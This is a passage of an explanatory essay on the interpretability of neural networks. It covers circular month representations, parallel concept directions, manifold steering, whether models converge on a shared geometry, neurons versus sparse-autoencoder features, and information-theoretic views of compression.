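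Results depend heavily on which feature researchers look for and which layer they examine. Researchers trained probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The probes identified black and white pieces with an accuracy of only 62–75%, but accuracy reached 99% when the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours". The model had represented whose piece it was linearly, but the researchers had first probed for colour. The theory of Park and colleagues covers only the final layer, but experiments most often find that probes and added vectors work best in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

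### Why the months form a circle

In language models, the vectors for the months form a loop, which places December next to January. A straight direction would put them at opposite ends, so it can't represent the time of year properly. The vectors for historical years form an open curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists many more such shapes, including surfaces on which image models arrange colours by hue and lightness. Researchers call these curves and surfaces feature manifolds.

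Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle from word counts. They began with word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. For each pair of words i and j, the relevant quantity is roughly

M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding both words in the same short stretch of text, and P(i)P(j) is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. Training produces vectors whose dot products approximate this table of associations. With a limited number of dimensions, the vectors keep the table's strongest patterns, its leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern that comes back unchanged, apart from its scale, when we multiply it by the table.

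The key assumption is a symmetry: the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar. January and March go together as strongly as June and August. Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Let each season have an association of 5 with itself, 2 with its neighbours and 1 with its opposite:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
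| Spring | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, gives 5 − 1 = 4 for winter, 2 − 2 = 0 for spring, 1 − 5 = −4 for summer and 2 − 2 = 0 for autumn. The result is four times the original pattern. The same is true of (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn, because moving every season along by one leaves the table unchanged. The two patterns are equally strong, so they appear together. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which is a circle in calendar order. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) is only doubled, so it matters less. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) is the strongest, but it has the same value for every season, and researchers remove it by subtracting the average.

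With twelve months, the two contrasts become a cosine and a sine. Give month j the angle θⱼ = 2πj/12, and let C(d) be the association between months d steps apart. Multiplying the table by the pattern cos(nθⱼ), which goes through n cycles a year, gives

Σ C(d) cos(n(θⱼ + θ_d)) = cos(nθⱼ) Σ C(d) cos(nθ_d) − sin(nθⱼ) Σ C(d) sin(nθ_d)

where the sums run once round the calendar. The last sum is zero, because three months later and three months earlier have the same association but opposite sines. So the cosine comes back multiplied by λₙ = Σ C(d) cos(nθ_d), and the same steps give the same multiplier for the sine. If association falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest pair, n = 1, is the strongest. The leading coordinates of month j are then proportional to (cos θⱼ, sin θⱼ), which is a point on a circle. Faster oscillations add smaller ripples.

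Years don't form a cycle, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. This reasoning also explains how a linear probe can recover a year from such a curve. The probe adds up waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. A linear probe's success on dates therefore doesn't prove that the dates lie along a line.

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal states of large language models, and found close agreement. They also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia table. The circle of months still appeared in vectors of 1,000 dimensions, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach", so the months' co-occurrences with other words preserve their order.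 The proofs apply to word embeddings, though, and a transformer can also adapt to context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes cleaner from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain.

Models don't represent every ordered quantity as a neat curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined three models with 2.6 to 9.2 billion parameters. The average activations for different depths of nested brackets, and for different columns of a table, were nearly one-dimensional. The average activations for numbers of different sizes in ordinary text needed four or five dimensions and showed no clear order, though a linear probe could partly recover the size. Bassi and Tomar suggest that neat curves appear when the model can compute the quantity from the token itself, but they studied only a few tasks.

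### When training produces parallel directions

Karkada and colleagues explain curves by the statistics of text. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, ask when training should produce straight, parallel directions. They study networks that learn about two properties, such as shape and colour. They subtract the representation of a red circle from that of a red square, do the same for the blue shapes, and measure the angle between the two differences. If the differences are parallel, the network represents shape the same way whatever the colour.

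Let s be the part of the representation that depends on shape alone, and m the part that depends on the particular combination of shape and colour. The red difference is then 2(s + m) and the blue difference 2(s − m). When s and m are at right angles, the cosine between the differences is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |m|² / |s|²

The differences are parallel (ν = 0) when there is no combination part, and at right angles (ν = 1) when s and m are equally large.

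Yang and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions, ν ends up at √(ν_input × ν_target), where ν_input and ν_target are the values of ν for the inputs and for the targets the network must learn. If ν is 1 in the inputs and 1/16 in the targets, it ends up at 1/4 and the cosine at 0.6. If the targets have no combination part, the directions end up parallel whatever the inputs. Labels such as "square" and "red" meet that condition, but the next words in a text are noisier, so the proof doesn't guarantee parallel directions in a language model.

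They also prove that extra layers bring the final alignment closer to that of the targets. Small starting weights can make the directions almost parallel for a long stretch of training, even if the alignment eventually declines. For very wide networks with either of two common types of nonlinear function, they prove that applying the function can't strengthen positive alignment and generally weakens it. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google language model, by removing the nonlinear function from one MLP and measuring 18 concepts across pairs of languages, such as "man" and "hombre". Alignment rose for all 18, and probes generalised as well or better for 17. The average gain in generalisation was small, about one percentage point, but in the direction the theory predicts. The exact results on final alignment assume highly simplified networks and only two properties, so they explain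 why parallel directions are common but don't predict which concepts in a large model will have them.

### Steering along the curve

A shape could reflect the statistics of text without affecting the model's answers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether shape affects the answers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions about days, months, letters and people's ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all the questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

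They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. When the answer is Friday, the model also gives a little probability to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between the same activations matched less well.

The researchers then steered the model from one answer to another. They replaced its activation with each of 50 points on a path between the two averages, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the favoured answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more probable than any day. They scored each path by adding up how far its outputs strayed from the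 natural output curve. On average, the total for straight paths was about 2.8 times the total for curved ones.

| Task | Correlation with output distances (curve / straight line) | Straying from natural outputs (curve / straight line) | Reverse test: fit to the activation curve (optimised path / straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
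| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Part of this advantage is built in. The curved path goes through or near the average activation for every day on the way, so the model would be expected to name those days. The reverse test, in the last column, is harder to pass. The researchers started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the location of the activation curve. The paths they found followed the curve much better than a straight line did, although the match for ages was far from perfect. Layer 28 is also close to the end of this 32-layer model, where activations and outputs are bound to be closely related. The results are good evidence that the shape matters for producing an answer, but weaker evidence that the model uses the circle to work the answer out.

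Steering also worked for a structure that the model could have learned only from its prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by wandering between neighbouring points. The model's activations came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid. Moving the activations along one dimension of the sheet changed the predicted position in that dimension and barely affected the other. The words' ordinary meanings did not help with this task, so geometry can also capture relations that hold only within one text.

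### Does the geometry help a model infer?

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a task from neuroscience. On each trial, a person or model sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong answer earns nothing. At some point, without warning, all the correct answers reverse. Someone who has memorised the answer to each word must then relearn all four, but someone who has understood that there are two sets of rules can make one mistake on "baf", infer that the rules have changed, and get "zir" right the next time it appears.

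Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy was above chance on the first new word after the mistake. People met this standard more often than the models did, and larger open models met it more often than smaller ones. They then tested whether the shift from one set of rules to the other had the same direction in activation space for every nonsense word. Yang and colleagues study the same kind of alignment. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), a review of work on brains and artificial networks, reports that this alignment also appears in recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus.

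The alignment was 0.50 in sessions with inference and 0.41 in sessions without. A classifier trained on one pair of words to tell the two sets of rules apart was 85% accurate on other words in sessions with inference, compared with 75% in sessions without. The model represented the words themselves about equally well in both. Inference was therefore associated with a more general representation of the rules, though the differences were modest.

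Two experiments tested whether parallel directions cause the inference. Fine-tuning models on examples of the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the directions more parallel, but fine-tuning also changes many other things. The second, more direct experiment trained the models only to make these directions parallel, not to predict answers. The share rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word rose from 45% to 63%. Most of the benefit came from applying the constraint to the middle and higher layers, and applying it to the lower layers alone had little effect.

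This is the best evidence so far that a particular geometry helps a model to generalise. However, the training procedure needs information about which set of rules is in force on each trial to make the directions parallel, so the models may have benefited from that information as well as from the geometry. The experiment also tested only one kind of inference, working out a hidden rule from feedback, and not inferences such as concluding that Rex is an animal because Rex is a dog.

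### Do different models share one geometry?

If geometry reflects the statistics of the data, and the data reflect the world, then different models might end up with the same geometry. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images. They found that more capable language models had representations more like those of vision models.

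Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can produce part of this trend. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items in one model with those in another. With a fixed number of items, unrelated random vectors get a higher CKA score the more dimensions they have. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and a deeper model has more chances to score high by luck.

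Their remedy is to measure what chance would produce. If item 1 is a photograph of a harbour and its caption, they shuffle the captions so that the photograph goes with some other text, and then recalculate the score. They do this many times and take a high value from the results, typically the 95th percentile, as the new zero. With a maximum score of 1, the calibrated score is

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

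or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. When a study reports the best match over all layers, they repeat the whole search for each shuffle.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Before calibration, CKA scores rose with the ability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with size. Another score counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. About 1% would match by chance (10 out of 1,023). This score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration.

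The models' representations thus increasingly match in which things are near each other, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because matching overall geometry guarantees matching neighbours, but not the reverse. Two models might both place harbours next to boats, for example, while one places harbours closer to airports and the other places them closer to beaches. The language models in the study come from three older families, so the result might not hold for current models. It still matters for meaning, because it suggests that local similarity depends less than large-scale arrangement does on the particular model, or even on whether the model learned from words or pictures.

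### Nearness and its limits

Geometry accounts best for category, similarity, and properties with a natural order, such as dates, ages and weekdays. It also partly accounts for how meanings combine, because a model can change one property without changing another when their directions are independent. Whether it also captures typicality depends on whether distances within a category match people's typicality ratings.

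Similarity between vectors doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. "Hot" and "cold" both occur with "water", "weather" and "tap", so a model that learns from co-occurrence will give them similar vectors, just as it does with "hot" and "warm". But "the water is warm" means roughly the same as "the water is hot", while "the water is cold" contradicts it. Distance is also the same in both directions, so the distance between "dog" and "animal" can't show that being a dog implies being an animal but not the reverse.

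Directions represent relations better than distances do, but adding a fixed vector can't represent every relation. If adding v to "hot" gave "cold", and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then adding v twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero. The same problem arises for any relation that runs both ways, such as being a synonym or a sibling. A fixed vector also can't represent a relation that takes many things to one thing. If adding v to both "dog" and "cat" gave "animal", then "dog" and "cat" would have the same vector.

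A more flexible rule multiplies the vector by a matrix before adding anything. This can, for instance, reverse a vector along a hot–cold axis without changing its other properties. But Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which even this kind of rule worked for only some relations. It captured the relation between countries and their capitals but not the one between companies and their chief executives, although the models were accurate on both sets of facts. Later work found that such rules tend to work when the related names often appear together in the training data.

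Even when a rule works, it doesn't show which relation it represents. The step from "France" to "Paris" and from "Japan" to "Tokyo" could stand for "capital of" or "largest city in", and adding more countries whose capital is also their largest city won't settle which. Testing the rule on Turkey would, because its capital is Ankara and its largest city is Istanbul.

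## Should a model be described in neurons, learned features or curves?

The circuits and shapes found so far are made of different units. Lindsey and colleagues traced the path from Dallas to Austin through features that a second network had learned, while Karkada and colleagues treated the months as points on a circle. Neither team worked with neurons, the units the model computes with. The choice of unit affects which meanings a researcher finds.

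Suppose that two neurons, A and B, both have an activity of 1 on French texts, and that a mention of dogs adds 1 to A alone. A later part of the model promotes words about dogs in proportion to A − B. In terms of neurons, A responds to French or dogs and promotes words about dogs, while B responds to French and suppresses them. In terms of directions, a single unit, A − B, responds to dogs and promotes words about them. Both descriptions fit the numbers exactly, but they can lead to different conclusions about meaning. Someone who labelled A "dogs" after reading only English passages would call its activity on a French recipe an error. The same label on the direction A − B would produce no such error, because A − B is zero on that recipe.

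### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls two attempts in 2023 to score how interpretable they were. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

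Superposition seemed to explain why a single neuron responds to unrelated things. If a model combines Korean text and academic citations in one neuron only because they rarely occur together, the combination is a by-product of fitting many features into few neurons, and studying it teaches us little about how the model organises meanings. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* described uninterpretable neurons as a serious roadblock and learned features as a possible way past it.

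Some of these neurons may make more sense than they seem to, though. A comment under the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of entropy, which goes up in various situations, including when two gases mix. Those situations seem unrelated only to someone who lacks the concept of entropy.

Learned features also have drawbacks, starting with the errors that a dictionary leaves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dictionary's features can split into finer ones or stay inactive on cases that a more specific feature covers, so they may be polysemantic too.

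### The return to neurons

Recent models such as Llama and Qwen use a different kind of neuron from the simple ReLU type. It computes two numbers from the incoming vector x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The vectors g and u are two sets of input weights. SiLU is a function that turns large negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate. The neuron multiplies its activity a by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. If g · x is 2 and u · x is −3, the activity is about 1.76 × (−3), or −5.3, and the neuron adds −5.3w. Because a can be positive or negative, one neuron can change the stream in two opposite directions, and researchers often label these two "poles" separately.

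Arora and colleagues asked whether a circuit needs more neurons than learned features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much each neuron or feature influenced the gap between the two verbs' scores, kept the most influential ones as the circuit, and set the rest to their average activity. If the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0 with everything set to its average, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9.

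Earlier comparisons favoured SAE features over neurons, but they represented neurons by the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, where the contributions of all the neurons have already mixed. When Arora and colleagues used the activities of the neurons themselves, circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons, while nothing encourages features to line up with the output coordinates. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed for a given input and needs one backward pass instead of the older method's ten. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and disabling them removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb.

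They also repeated the Dallas experiment with Llama in place of Claude. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they chose 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found among learned features. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

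Strikingly, two models and two kinds of unit gave the same groups, but the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they made sense. The labels also describe the neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the automated description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'". That neuron clearly affects this answer, but a researcher who found it in another circuit might never connect it with Texas.

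In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme values, so researchers can largely ignore the weak activity that makes many neurons look incoherent.

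They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Research agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is easy to tell apart from a passage about Colorado. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activity predicted from its description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what a neuron contributes when it is strongly active.

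Cammarata, a co-author of that study, argues that the messy neurons in InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence, came from ordinary flaws in its architecture. When he fixed these flaws without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks learned coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would suggest.

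His main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that much of what looks polysemantic comes from growth during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

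### Judging a neuron by what it writes

All these studies rely partly on the passages that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from these inputs, but in both cases it adds "John". The software is John the Ripper, and tradition names John as the author of the Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't include the name.

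Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron adds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the model's final matrix and ignores the layers in between. The J-lens accounts for those layers by using Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier vector changes slightly. Anthropic averages these tables over many positions in text to get one matrix for each layer.

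A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the final matrix uses the first number to score "Paul" and the second to score "John". If a neuron in a middle layer writes (1, 0), the logit lens gives "Paul" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. But if the later layers, on average, turn a nudge of (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the J-lens gives "Paul" 0.2 and "John" 0.9, so the neuron promotes "John" even though the vector it writes points towards "Paul".

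Using this approach, Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which addresses the concern that each layer uses its own code. Facts were spread out, as earlier researchers had thought. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

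The 1% figure doesn't measure whether neurons respond to unrelated inputs, which is the problem that made people give up on them. The "John" neuron does respond to unrelated inputs, although it consistently promotes the same word. That word alone doesn't distinguish an evangelist from a piece of software, so other parts of the model must do so. Because the lens produces lists of words, it is also better suited to neurons that promote words than to neurons that, for example, change where a later attention head attends. And because it averages over contexts, it can miss effects that occur only in some of them. Anthropic reports that noisy positions can corrupt the average, and has built an improved version of the lens that mostly discards those positions.

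Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons did better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because a broad property such as harmfulness is spread over many neurons, each of which covers part of it.

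### Connections that only do harm

Even if every neuron were clean, the connections between units might not be. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues looked for bad connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They considered its 1,024 neurons polysemantic and replaced them with 4,096 learned features. They then worked out the roughly 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs.

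The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting that "E" follows "IN". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths through the model usually outweigh this connection, but whenever it affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights and attribute them to superposition, since 4,096 tokens share a residual stream of 256 dimensions. A poor dictionary of features can't explain this connection, because it runs directly from one token to another.

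Turner and colleagues scored each connection on how much it changes the model's output (effectiveness) and on whether it improves the predictions (helpfulness). A connection can be strong but ineffective if the token it promotes is always very unlikely. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, which lowers that probability by about 7%. But that still left about 50 million of the 331 million connections, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference won't by itself make the model readable, and that researchers need better units. Some researchers have tried to split the weights themselves into components.

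This result limits what clean neurons could achieve, but it doesn't refute Cammarata's main claim that neurons don't group things arbitrarily. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so some of their output vectors must overlap, and even perfectly clean neurons can have accidental connections. Arora and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring influence on actual sentences, where an accidental connection from an inactive neuron has no effect. The problem remains for anyone trying to read a neuron circuit directly from the weights.

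Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on any one score. His 90% depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. The idea of growth makes it harder to decide what counts as a single job. If "do it yourself" is an offshoot of "iy", a patient researcher could probably find a chain of links between many pairs of jobs. One could test this by mixing pairs from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons and seeing whether raters can tell them apart. The repaired image model shows that messy neurons aren't inevitable, but it doesn't show what causes them in a language model. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

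### When features break up a curve

Researchers who study geometry have a different complaint about learned features. An SAE describes activations with separate directions, and it may need many of them to describe one curve. Goodfire gives the example of a language model in which words that rhyme to some degree with "-ore" lie along a single curve. Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end.

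The SAE needed 23 features to rebuild this curve, and their automated labels include the token "Horde", words beginning with "import-", the word "Corporate" in titles, party names in legal opinions, and the sides of triangles. No label mentions rhyme. Seventeen of the labels involve the letters "or", so someone who saw the whole list would notice a pattern. But they would probably think it was about spelling, often at the beginnings of words, when the curve concerns how words sound at the end.

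Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how SAEs come to represent curves like this. Imagine the four seasons on a circle around the point (2, 2), with winter at (3, 2), spring at (2, 3), summer at (1, 2) and autumn at (2, 1). An SAE can represent the circle in several ways:

| Pattern | Features used for the seasons | What a researcher would notice |
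|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | Two, one for each coordinate, both active in every season | The whole circle, but neither feature stands for a season |
| Shattering | Four, one for each season, active one at a time | Sensible labels, but no sign that the seasons form a circle |
| Dilution | Many overlapping ones, several active at a time | Fragments that are hard to name or fit together |

They first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, placed them in a space of 128 dimensions, and added a few together for each data point. They then trained SAEs with 512 features on this data. Compact capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. The shapes shattered with fewer active features and became diluted with more.

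For a real model, they trained five designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variation in its activations. For each known curve, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the curve these could rebuild. The fit kept improving until there were well over as many features as the curve has dimensions, so the SAEs had diluted the curves. On the curve for calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the last digit, active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives another example, a curve of temperatures with a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and one for extreme heat at the other. Each label is reasonable, but someone reading both could take them for separate topics and miss the temperature scale that joins them.

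If the fragments belong together, it should be possible to reassemble them. The directions of the features are a poor guide. In the seasons example, the directions of summer and autumn, which are neighbours, have a cosine of 0.8, while those of winter and summer, which are opposites, have a cosine of about 0.87. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which features are active together. They set sᵢ to +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model:

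p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. Because hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, Jᵢⱼ measures the direct tie between i and j. Jᵢⱼ is positive if the two features tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Either is a sign of a shared curve, since the two coordinates in compact capture always occur together and shattered features for winter and summer never do.

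This measure separated the groups of features well on curves for colours, days and temperatures. A simpler measure of how often features are active together also worked well, but comparing the features' directions did not. Without a specified target, the method recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the groups. Goodfire has since built an alternative to the SAE whose basic unit has several dimensions. On artificial data, it recovered whole shapes better than a standard SAE did, even when the SAE could use its best directions.

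These results show that SAEs are an awkward tool for curves, but an SAE that rebuilds the activations well must still preserve their shape somewhere. Bhalla and colleagues found many of their curves by writing sentences that varied one thing, such as the temperature, and inputs that vary smoothly may well produce activations that do too. But when they moved an activation along a curve, the model's answers changed smoothly, as in the steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. Even so, Bhalla and colleagues describe their use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

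### What the dispute is about

Part of the dispute is about facts. Neurons have a special status inside an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The coordinates of the residual stream, where Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs, have no such status. So the studies that favour neurons and those that favour curves largely examine different parts of the model. Kowal, Lewis and McGrath worked on both the neuron study by Tigges and colleagues and the study of curves. Both accounts could be right if, for example, each of many neurons covers one stretch of a curve.

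It is also a matter of fact whether the connection from "IN" to "utions" harms predictions and whether steps along a curve produce sensible answers. Whether a neuron's jobs are related is partly factual too, but the answer also depends, at present heavily, on human judgement of what counts as related.

The rest is a choice of description, since two sets of units can carry exactly the same information and differ only in what they make easy to see, as with the neurons A and B and the directions built from them. Neurons are useful for finding which part of the model to change, and they don't require a second network that could introduce errors. However, even a single question about Dallas involved 257 of them. Learned features can capture a property that many neurons share, such as smallness in three languages. The curve shows that "warm" lies between "cold" and "hot", a relation among many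 activations that neither neurons nor learned features readily show.

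## Do models compress concepts as people do?

The word "bird" covers both robins and penguins because it leaves out their size, their habitat and whether they can fly. Language models also have to leave out details. According to the Princeton blog post *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a model's training text fills tens of terabytes, while the model itself fills only gigabytes. If models and people discard the same details, that is evidence that they have similar concepts. This question concerns how much information the activations hold, so researchers can study it without first choosing between neurons, learned features and curves.

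### Measuring information in bits

If a model gives the next token a probability p, encoding that token takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, because picking out one of eight equally likely options takes three yes-or-no questions. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token the model is certain of takes 0 bits.

Entropy is the average number of bits an optimal code needs to encode an outcome. Suppose that after "The kettle is on the" a model gives "stove" a probability of 1/2, "table" 1/4, and "shelf" and "floor" 1/8 each. If those probabilities are right, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3, or 1.75 bits.

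Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. If someone is thinking of an apple, a pear, a hammer or a saw, each equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. Once they reveal whether it is a fruit or a tool, two options remain and the entropy falls to 1 bit. The category therefore carries 1 bit of information about the object.

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, asks how few bits are enough when some error is acceptable. The aim is to minimise

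I(X;X̂) + λ E[d(X,X̂)]

where X is the original and X̂ is the version rebuilt after compression. The first term, the rate, counts the bits that X̂ keeps about X. In the second, d measures how bad it is to get X̂ in place of X, E takes the average, and λ sets how much error matters compared with bits. An MP3 file discards sounds outside the normal range of human hearing, so for people the distortion is small. For a bat it would be large.

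The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed around 2000, replaces this measure of error with a target. It minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where Z is the representation and Y is whatever the representation should help to predict. The first term is the cost of keeping information about the input. The second is the reward for information about the target, and β is the number of bits about the input that it is worth keeping to gain one bit about the target.

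Let X be the four objects, Y be whether the object is edible, and β be 2. A representation that keeps the exact object has 2 bits about X and 1 about Y, so it scores 2 − 2 = 0. One that keeps only "fruit or tool" scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is the best possible score. One that groups apple with hammer and pear with saw keeps 1 bit about X but none about Y, so it scores 1. Keeping nothing scores 0. If β were below 1, keeping nothing would be best, because one bit about the object gives at most one bit about whether it is edible.

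If Y is instead whether the object's name begins with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, the best representation groups apple with hammer. The formula gives the most compact representation that keeps the relevant information, but the researcher decides what is relevant by choosing d or Y.

### Categories without typicality

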